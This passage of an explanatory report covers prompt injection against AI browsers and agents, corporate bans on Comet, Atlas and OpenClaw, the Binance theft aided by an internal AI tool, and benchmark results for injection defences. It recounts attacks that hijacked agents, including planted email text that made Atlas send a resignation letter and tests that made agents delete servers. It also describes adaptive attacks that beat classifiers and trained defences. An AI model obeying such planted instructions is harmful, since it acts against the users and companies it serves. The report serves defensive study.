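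Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. The flaw seemed fixed by 13 August, so Brave published the details a week later. It then found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed", according to PPC Land. Perplexity may have blocked the demonstrated attack but not its variants, which would explain part of the disagreement. Two months after the August fix, Brave found that injections could also reach the agent through screenshots. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib call indirect prompt injection a "systemic challenge" for all AI browsers. Brave was criticising a competitor, but it was also building an agent for its own browser and had to solve the same problem.

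### Safeguards in Atlas and Chrome

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, and users soon posted examples of injections that worked against it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to two safeguards. In logged-out mode, the agent works without the user's credentials. Watch Mode is supposed to keep the user attentive when the agent is on a sensitive site. OpenAI also designed its agents to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase.

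Logged-out mode is the strongest of these protections because it removes the sessions an attacker wants to use. The attack on Comet would have failed if the agent had not been logged in to Gmail. But an agent without logins cannot answer the user's email or file an expense claim, which is the kind of work a company would buy it for. Watch Mode and confirmations allow these tasks but rely on the user to notice a bad action. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, most of the testers approved a dangerous command.

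*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI also trained a language model to attack Atlas. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including reasoning that OpenAI does not show to outsiders. The attacking model uses this record to improve the injection, and it can repeat the process several times. OpenAI then trains the browser agent to resist the attacks that succeeded. One successful attack used an email containing instructions to resign. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

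In the same December post, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expected its training to reduce the risk but published no figures on how much it had. It also advised users to choose logged-out mode for tasks that did not require a login, and to avoid broad requests such as asking the agent to deal with all their email. These precautions are sensible, but they discourage many of the uses that OpenAI promoted.

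Google put more of the protection for Chrome's Gemini agent outside the agent itself. A second model, which Google calls the "user alignment critic", checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, and can veto it. According to 9to5Google, this model receives only a description of the action and never the unfiltered web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. After repeated failures, Chrome returns control to the user. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task and asks the user to confirm some actions, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

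The site limit works well against attacks like the one on Comet, because summarising a Reddit discussion doesn't require access to Gmail. It is less useful when the task is to answer email, because the hostile message and the private data are on the same site. The second model might still catch an unexpected resignation letter, but it would probably have more trouble with a reply that went to the right person and contained the wrong facts.

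### Gartner's advice to block

Gartner, a research firm that advises corporate technology departments, told security chiefs in December 2025 that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* attributes the quotation to Gartner analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts.

Indirect prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons for advising a pause. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists mistaken purchases, passwords lost to phishing sites and employees who have the agent complete their security training for them. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Xu adds that the browser may send whatever is on the page to the provider's servers, and that many products keep such data by default. A company that followed the advice may therefore have been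 worried about outside attacks, agents' own mistakes, leaks by employees or any combination of these.

Xu presented the block as temporary. After reviewing the provider's service, he said, a company could run a pilot limited to low-risk tasks and employees who understood AI well, with data retention turned off. He also suggested starting with suppliers the company already trusted, such as Microsoft for a company whose data was in Microsoft 365.

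Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. In *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line*, Leland (2026) writes that security teams struggle to understand the tools already in use at their companies, and that shadow AI adds to the difficulty. Leland works for Island, which sells a browser that employers can control, so he has an interest in describing the problem as serious. Blocking a product can still work after it has spread, because a company can remove an application from the computers it manages.

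A more practical difficulty is that the agents do not stay in separate products. Companies that blocked Comet and Atlas could still have Chrome and Edge on every computer, and both acquired agents. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* then scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and announced that its functions were moving into the ChatGPT desktop app, with an extension for Chrome. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes this as a reorganisation of products rather than a retreat from AI browsing. An employer that had blocked Atlas by name now had to decide separately whether to block the app and the extension.

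### Whether the advice still held in late 2026

Eight months after Gartner's report, employers still had strong security reasons to be cautious about AI browsers. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, showed attacks on Comet, Atlas, Edge with Copilot, Chrome with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude browser extension. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that they used Comet to take over a PC and steal every password in a user's 1Password account. They also made Atlas publish private code, Claude send phishing emails, and Gemini delete servers at AWS.

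Chrome performed best, because the researchers could not reach the user's local files and struggled to send Gemini to a malicious address. Google was also the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity reported. The others said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or did not consider them worth fixing. This supports Xu's view that employers should judge each supplier separately, although deleted servers would be a serious loss even with the best of the five products.

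Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn its advice by late 2026, and SC Media was still citing it in August. But Gartner was also advising companies on controlled use. Two of the three analysts who recommended the block helped write a February 2026 guide to secure enterprise browsers, which let an employer set and enforce rules on what happens in the browser. According to a page about the guide from Palo Alto Networks, which sells such a browser, Gartner clients' enquiries about these browsers roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Most of that growth came before Comet and Atlas existed, so AI browsers cannot have started it. By October 2026, Alspach (2026), in *10 Browser Security Vendors Making Moves In 2026*, attributed a new push by security companies to the use of AI tools and agents.

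Companies seldom announce which browsers they block, so less is known about what individual employers did. No large employer is publicly known to have blocked AI browsers on Gartner's advice and then allowed them again. Restrictions on OpenClaw are better documented because several companies imposed them openly.

### OpenClaw at work

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It can read email, manage files and run commands, and users instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. Add-ons called skills extend what it can do. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, explains that the agent decides when to use a skill and how to combine several, so a small mistake in its permissions can have large effects. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told her that more access makes such an agent both more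 interesting and more dangerous.

Security researchers found weaknesses in OpenClaw beyond prompt injection. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that many users had left its control panel open to the internet, and Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm DVULN warned that outsiders could read information from a misconfigured panel. Assured (2026) lists malicious add-ons among the risks, and TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks* reports fake copies on GitHub that installed malware. Gartner called the risks "unacceptable" and the design "insecure by default", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *The 'Absolute Nightmare' in Your DMs* (2026).

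By 8 February 2026, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, which runs the marketplace app Karrot, had told employees not to use OpenClaw at work, according to Seo (2026) in *AI Freely Controls Computers*. The project had settled on that name only on 29 January. Kakao confirmed that it had restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices "to protect the company's information assets". Seo writes that no Korean company had formally announced a ban on a specific AI tool since the restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier.

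Meta reportedly banned OpenClaw too. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) names Meta in an AI-written summary, which is weaker evidence than Kakao's own statement. In March, China's central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* calls this a ban in its headline, but the article describes a warning. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for developers who built on OpenClaw.

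Kakao's rule on OpenClaw covered only internal use, and the company later connected PlayMCP, its platform for AI tools, to the agent, according to Digital Today. The two decisions are compatible because offering customers a connection to selected services carries less risk for Kakao than letting the agent run freely on an employee's work computer.

These restrictions are some of the clearest evidence that buyers acted on a demonstrated weakness before a large loss. Kakao cited neither a theft nor a new law, and the Korean companies acted about two weeks before Yue lost her emails. But Kakao did not mention prompt injection, and a program that can read files and run commands would worry a security department even if nobody could hijack it. The bans therefore suggest more concern about access than about any one attack.

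### Blocking or managed use

A block is a reasonable response to a new product with unknown flaws, especially if the company has no urgent use for it. It is easy to impose and protects the computers it covers even against attacks that nobody has discovered yet. Like Samsung's chatbot ban, it does not cover personal devices. An employee could run OpenClaw on a home computer and connect it to a work email account, so the company also has to stop unapproved software from connecting to work accounts.

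Employers can allow these tools while limiting the harm they could do. Assured advises companies to find out where OpenClaw is already running, then decide whether to approve it, add safeguards or prohibit it. Companies that allow it can run it in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer, give it credentials that expire quickly and prohibit downloads from its public marketplace of skills. Sophos, a security company, is stricter and considers OpenClaw safe only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data. For an AI browser, the equivalent is a separate profile logged in only to the sites a task requires.

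The people behind OpenClaw accept much of the employers' criticism. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) writes that IT departments in most organisations ban such agents by default, and that organisations want stronger security and governance standards before they adopt them. He cites no survey, and he was announcing a version meant to solve the problem. Still, this is unflattering for Lin to admit about the project's own product, and it matches what the Korean companies did.

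OpenClaw Enterprise adds audit records, detailed permissions and firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. OpenAI started the project and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA helped develop it. In September 2026 it had not reached version 1.0, and Lin recommended it only for internal pilots. He names two companies that are testing it, Red Hat and OpenAI, but both helped build it, so their pilots are weak evidence of whether an ordinary buyer would lift a ban. OpenAI is also far from cautious in its own use. It gives its agents full access to codebases, and Lin quotes an employee who praises one that can find a fault, write the fix and merge it into the company's code.

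## The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

A company that blocks outside agents can still be exposed through its own AI tools. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Nine days earlier, they had used one of its internal AI tools to get from one engineer's computer to two others. The Block's *Binance* puts the loss at about 4.4% of the exchange's reserves and about four times the previous record for a crypto theft, the $1.5 billion taken from Bybit in February 2025.

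Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. It listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques but explained far less about the tool than about the rest of the attack.

### From a software download to the wallets

According to Binance's findings, quoted in Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), an engineer who helped run Binance's wallet systems searched online for a popular AI coding tool in June. He ended up installing a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. A person familiar with the incident said the attackers had placed it in a search advertisement, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Binance's security team noticed the problem, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers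 knew what his job was and who worked with him on the wallet systems.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a different software engineer through a genuine job-hunting site. After interviews with a supposed personnel officer and the "CEO" of a fictitious company, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer. The assignment installed malware that replaced a legitimate programming tool with a malicious copy and let the attackers run commands.

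Binance called this "0-day malware" that its security software had failed to detect. The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that there is no such thing. A zero-day is normally a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, whereas Binance's employees had been persuaded to run a malicious program. His objection is fair, because the label makes the infection sound harder to prevent than it was.

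On 20 October, the attackers used the infected computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the wallet engineer they had targeted in June, and the other to a programmer who worked on the wallets. They found a token on the wallet engineer's computer that allowed its holder to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

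On 29 October, they logged in to the wallet programmer's computer with credentials stolen from the June victim, deployed a container and ran a malicious script. This gave them access to the internal service that signs, and so authorises, cryptocurrency transfers. In four minutes they moved about 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five "hot" wallets, which stay connected to the internet.

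They also used the signing service to exploit EIP-7702, a feature of the Ethereum blockchain that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program on the blockchain without revealing the account's private key. The attackers delegated control over part of a Binance wallet to their own program. According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), Binance needed about four hours to end this, partly because the delegation was recorded on the blockchain and halting withdrawals did not cancel it. Binance also splits control of its keys among several parties to make theft harder, so nobody could revoke the delegation at once with a single key.

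### The stolen money and the attribution to North Korea

By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, leaving roughly $3.5 billion out of reach. Most of the frozen money was in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value, whose issuers can block them. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether in this way. The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle froze nearly $1.57 billion and $800 million respectively, according to The Straits Times' *Crypto exchanges call for quick moves to bolster defences after Binance heist*. In an interview published on 2 December, Binance's co-chief executive Richard Teng put the total frozen at between $2.7 billion and $3 billion, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026). Binance covered customers' losses from its own funds.

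The FBI attributed the theft on 31 October to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored group, and said it had seen the group's members converting the stolen assets into ether. The blockchain analysis firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis also found similarities to earlier attacks blamed on North Korea. The sister of North Korean leader Kim Jong-un called the FBI's claim a "grave political provocation", according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). North Korea routinely denies such thefts, so its denial does little to weaken the attribution.

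### What Binance left out about the AI tool

The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes Binance as saying that on 20 October the attackers used a "springboard" to reach the other engineers. Mynavi News notes that Binance did not explain which function of the AI tool the attackers abused. It is also unclear whether the tool was a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that could run commands on employees' computers.

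Some press accounts make claims that Binance did not. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a "flaw" in the tool, but the passages it quotes from Binance don't mention one. ITPro and The National both say the attackers took over the two engineers' wallets, but the attackers took over the engineers' computers and stole from Binance's wallets. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI write one's code. The engineer in June was looking for an AI coding tool, but there is no evidence that AI-written code played any part in the theft.

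Several explanations fit Binance's wording. The tool may have worked as designed, carrying out requests from an employee account the attackers controlled. It may have stored credentials or conversations that the attackers could read. The attackers may have altered a component that the tool shared between employees, so colleagues' computers ran malicious code. Or they may have used prompt injection against another engineer's assistant.

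"Compromised" could mean that the attackers changed the tool or only that they gained access to it. Binance later rebuilt the tool, but this doesn't show which happened, because Binance said it had rebuilt or replaced every system the attackers touched. By early December, no later report had shown that the attack involved prompt injection. Binance had hired outside firms to audit its systems but had not said when they would finish.

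### How an internal AI tool can connect separate computers

An intruder who controls one computer usually has to reach others to find anything valuable, which security engineers call lateral movement. Companies make this harder by dividing their networks so that one employee's laptop cannot log in to a colleague's. An internal AI tool can provide a way around that division if it has access to many employees' computers, or if those computers automatically run whatever the tool sends them.

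A filter for hostile text offers little protection against an intruder who uses the tool through an employee's account, because the intruder's requests may look like an engineer's ordinary requests. Willison's trifecta does not describe this case well, since it concerns untrusted content that reaches an agent, and here the untrusted party is acting as the user.

The most important design choice is whose permissions the tool uses. If it can do only what the requesting employee could do, an intruder may find things faster but gains no new access. If the tool has wider permissions, it can become a confused deputy, and an intruder could use it to get from the laptop of an employee without wallet access to the laptop of one who has it. A company can reduce this risk by applying least privilege to the tool as well as to its users, and by stopping the tool from running commands on a colleague's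 computer. The company also needs a log showing which account made each request, because otherwise the tool's actions could be traceable only to the tool.

It is not known which of these measures Binance had in place. Whatever the mechanism, the tool apparently helped the attackers regain the access to the wallet engineer that they had lost in June, when Binance replaced his computer.

### Whether the victim's AI was the only novelty

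In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the new element was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. He lists the other elements of the attack as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says "None of it required a model." His company sells software that detects suspicious activity on Zoom calls, so he has a clearer commercial interest in the fake interview than in the AI tool.

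Segal is right about the steps he lists. In June, an AI product was only bait, and a tampered installer for any other program the engineer wanted could have worked as well. The fake recruiters shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. Landymore wonders whether AI produced them but has no evidence that it did. The final theft depended on stolen credentials, a token and the signing service.

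Even the step on 20 October might have been possible without AI. The Hacker News' *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device* (2026) describes a 2025 theft of millions of dollars that Google attributes to the same group with moderate confidence. A developer downloaded a malicious file on a personal device, transferred it to a work computer and opened it in a code editor with built-in AI. The attackers then entered the company's cloud systems, probably through sessions that were already logged in. They found more powerful credentials and reset the passwords of several valuable accounts. The article mentions no internal AI tool in these later steps.

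That case shows that the group had other methods, but those methods might not have worked at Binance. In 2025 the attackers moved from a developer's computer to the cloud, whereas at Binance they needed to reach particular colleagues' computers. They infected the first computer in September but did not reach the other two until 20 October, perhaps because they had trouble finding another route, or perhaps because they were patient. The AI tool gave them access they did not yet have, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether they could have gained it another way.

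Segal calls the theft the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI, but that claim needs more qualification. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes malware from August 2025 that used an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer to search for secrets. Attackers then used keys stolen in that campaign to take over one company's cloud systems within 72 hours. Binance may still be the first case of this size, and the first known one in which a company's internal AI tool helped an intruder get from one employee's computer to another's.

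People described other parts of the theft as unusual too. Segal's list omits the use of EIP-7702, which Binance called an "advanced" technique. Binance also considered the fake recruiters more deceptive than those it had seen before, and Chainalysis said the attackers appeared to launder the money in ways it had not observed before.

### Where the theft could have been stopped

Segal recommends running a stranger's code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This would probably have contained the September malware, but it would have been less useful in June, when the engineer believed he was installing ordinary software he wanted to keep.

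He also notes that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He does not know whether this happened at Binance. He recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, which costs almost nothing and could give a security team several weeks' warning.

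The attackers still needed the deployment token after reaching the wallet engineer's computer. Like the token in the PocketOS case, it was stored where anyone who controlled the machine could find it. Binance could have required a second person, working from another computer, to approve each deployment to the wallet systems.

The signing service was the last barrier, and Binance said the attackers used it to start transactions "outside the normal withdrawal process", according to The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used*. If the service had refused any transfer that did not match an approved withdrawal, control of three engineers' computers might not have been enough to move billions of dollars. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction. The AI tool helps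 explain how the attackers reached the wallet team, but the size of the loss depended much more on what the signing service would authorise.

### What changed afterwards

Binance said it had rebuilt the internal AI tool and its access controls, moved the affected wallet system to a new environment, replaced the engineers' computers and cancelled their credentials. It also tightened its controls on employees' devices and on the wallet service, and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. It is keeping some measures private so as not to help attackers, which is sensible. But it did not say what the rebuilt tool is no longer allowed to do, so other companies cannot copy the change that matters most for their own AI tools.

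No public evidence shows that a regulator, insurer or other company changed its requirements for AI tools because of the theft. Regulators took two other steps, neither of which concerned AI. Jaupi reports in *Fed, OCC check US banks after Binance hack* that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked US banks about unusual activity and disruptions. Binance gave its banking partners the same report it had published. Regulators also asked Binance to change what it held in its fund for protecting users, and it replaced the remaining bitcoin with a stablecoin.

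Other exchanges reacted quickly but also focused on other matters. Coinbase adjusted its offline storage of cryptographic keys, and the head of OKX called for a shared alert system so exchanges could freeze stolen funds sooner. The head of the security company Circuit said some companies planned more training against fake recruiters and similar tricks.

Insurers expect to ask crypto companies harder questions, according to *Binance $8 billion heist to prompt closer scrutiny by insurers* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne. The headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Jacqueline Quintal of the insurance broker Marsh expected more questions about similar attacks but no significant change in price or coverage. Many policies exclude state-backed attacks, and no available policy could have covered a loss of this size.

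These reactions came within weeks of the theft, and insurance policies typically run for a year, so new conditions could still appear at renewal. Peter Hardy, an insurance lawyer at Reed Smith, said that if the investigation found a specific weakness, insurers would require other clients to fix it. Binance has not yet identified a specific weakness in the AI tool.

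## How well defences against prompt injection hold up in tests

Insurers and corporate buyers who want to set conditions for AI tools need to know which safeguards work. EchoLeak showed that Microsoft's classifier could miss a malicious email, but a single incident can't show how often that happens. To measure this, researchers build test agents, plant hostile instructions in what the agents read, and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

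### How a test works

Much of this research uses a test that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office with email, a calendar and files. In each case, the agent gets a "user task", such as paying a bill saved in a file, and the attacker has a goal, called an "injection task", such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The researchers put the attacker's instruction in something the agent will read while doing the user task, in this example the bill. The test has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and pairing each user task with every injection task from the same setting gives 629 cases.

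Ordinary code then checks the simulated bank or mailbox to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes during one, and the attack success rate.

These scores make sense only together, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A weak model can also look safe because it fails at the attacker's task, and in 2024 the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 pairings. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that it also gives the agent the attackers' goals as ordinary requests, to check that the agent can carry them out.

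In the original AgentDojo tests, no model completed more than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector cut this to 8%. Later defences cut it to nearly zero, but part of that success came from the test's design. Li, Wen and colleagues point out in *AgentDyn* (2026) that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its initial plan. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions in outside text, so a defence can ignore all such instructions and still score well. In real work, harmless instructions are common. For example, a checkout page tells the customer to log in, and the shop emails a code to type in.

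Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. AgentDojo's standard attack never changes, so *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that uses failed attempts to write a new attack. DTap (2026) offers more than fifty simulated environments that imitate products such as PayPal and Google Workspace. Researchers now combine these tests. For example, *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to resist injection, uses AgentDojo, AgentDyn and DTap.

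### Marking, filtering and training

Spotlighting changes the appearance of outside text so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three modes. In delimiting, software puts a random marker before and after the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything between the markers. In datamarking, it puts a special character between all the words. In encoding, it converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits, and the model has to decode it.

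Stronger marking makes the input harder for the model to process, so the model may do its real task worse. Google tried a version that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack before the model processed them, and would probably work poorly in some languages. If that is right, the defence worked more because the model failed to recognise the instruction than because it respected the boundary between instructions and data.

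Classifiers such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields look for hostile text before it can influence the agent. The application then decides what to do with flagged messages. False alarms matter a lot because almost all email is harmless. If a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 emails a day, it raises about 100 false alarms a day. If ten real attacks also arrive and it catches six, security staff have to go through about 106 alerts to find those six, and they never see the other four. If the application blocks flagged messages automatically, employees lose about 100 legitimate emails a day.

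Developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. They show it examples in which outside text contains an order, and reward answers that stick to the user's request. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B trained in this way. It has the practical advantage of not discarding any text. In AgentDyn it completed 55% of the tasks, but attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues consider such training more realistic for companies than the other defences they tested.

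### What happens when attackers adapt

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest that Microsoft researchers ran to test such defences against determined attackers. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. They wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message the user had not requested. In the hardest version, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defence they faced, faced no penalty for failed attempts and learned how far each attempt had got, but they could not see the assistant's answer.

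Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the first phase succeeded from start to finish, but a team could make hundreds of them. In the hardest version with the model GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat the text classifier. The figure was 53% for Spotlighting and 44% for TaskTracker, which looks for signs in the model's internal activity that it has drifted from its task. A second language model acting as a judge did better, at 32%. When the organisers combined all the defences, about 17% of teams still got through.

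The judge also took more attempts to beat. Averaged over all versions of the task, successful teams failed 506 times before their first success against it, compared with 89 times against the classifier. The judge is more expensive to run because a language model has to read every email.

Emails that avoided detection were also less likely to work. About 19% of the emails that the defences flagged would have made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 4% of those that went unnoticed. An instruction disguised well enough to pass a filter is often too vague for the model to follow. This is a good reason to use several defences together, and in the contest's second phase nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. But the organisers had changed several defences at once, so it is impossible to tell from the contest which change helped.

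Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and revise the attack. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. Against Spotlighting, the rate rose from about 1% with a standard set of attacks to more than 95%, and against Meta SecAlign it rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a classifier, performed best among the filters, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

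These attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a classifier they could see the classifier's confidence scores. Someone who emails a stranger's Copilot gets no such help. Ma and colleagues therefore tested a weaker automated attacker, which learned only whether each attack had succeeded and had six rounds to improve. PIGuard had blocked every standard attack on agents running GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A weaker attacker does less damage, but the perfect scores against fixed attacks were still misleading.

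Filters and trained models do worse against new attacks because they learn from existing ones. They come to rely on features those attacks share, such as a commanding tone or a familiar phrase, and an attacker can drop these while asking for the same action. Fixed tests don't reveal this weakness because their attacks resemble the ones the defence learned from.

Users can unknowingly make attacks easier by telling an agent to do whatever an outside text says, such as working through an online to-do list. In Ma and colleagues' tests of PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, the revised attacks succeeded in 54% of cases when users gave this kind of instruction, compared with 17% when they spelled out the whole task. An attacker can present the harmful action as another item on the list, with nothing in it that looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

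### Attack rates for recent models

Model developers now publish attack success rates, but these vary greatly with the number of attempts and the setting. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's update of August 2026. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested eight models on simulated versions of 24 business services, including Gmail and Salesforce.

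| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
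| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Business services, no guard | Up to 5 | 32% | Dingeto and Leeney |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Business services, no guard | Up to 5 | 81% | Dingeto and Leeney |

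These tests used different attacks, so a reader cannot rank the models across them. Even within one test, the setting can matter more than the choice of model. Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts while coding, but attacks usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a graphical interface. The figures from AgentRedBench are probably too high in absolute terms, because Dingeto and Leeney filtered the scenarios beforehand using Claude Haiku 4.5. They treat the rates as upper limits that are mainly useful for comparing models. Haiku 4.5 failed in 79.5% of the scenarios, more than twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 from the same company.

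Sol's rate for direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, was about 0.05%. A company that looked only at this number would badly underestimate the risk from incoming email.

All of the models in the table have successors. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in the same week of September. The table is therefore better evidence of how the number of attempts and the settings affect results than of how safe the newest products are.

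### What a small chance per attempt adds up to

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Lowering the chance per attempt to 0.1% brings this down to about 10%. A tenfold improvement in a model is valuable, but an attacker can cancel it out by sending ten times as many emails.

If attempts were independent, Opus 4.5's 4.7% attack success rate on a single attempt would rise to about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that the 4.7% is an average across scenarios that vary widely, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and almost never in others, where further attempts add little.

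If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 assistants and it has a 0.1% chance of working on each, the expected number of successes is ten, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the assistants share one widely used model, the successes may cluster, so the email might fail everywhere or work at a great many companies at once.

None of these percentages is the probability that a particular company will suffer a breach, which also depends on whether anyone attacks it, whether its agent reads the attacker's text, and what the agent can do.

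### Keeping the plan away from the email

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the harm a malicious email can cause even if no filter detects it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example asks an agent to find the delivery date in supplier C's latest email and send it to the warehouse manager.

1. A planning model receives the buyer's request and nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date, looks up the manager's address in the company directory and sends the date there.
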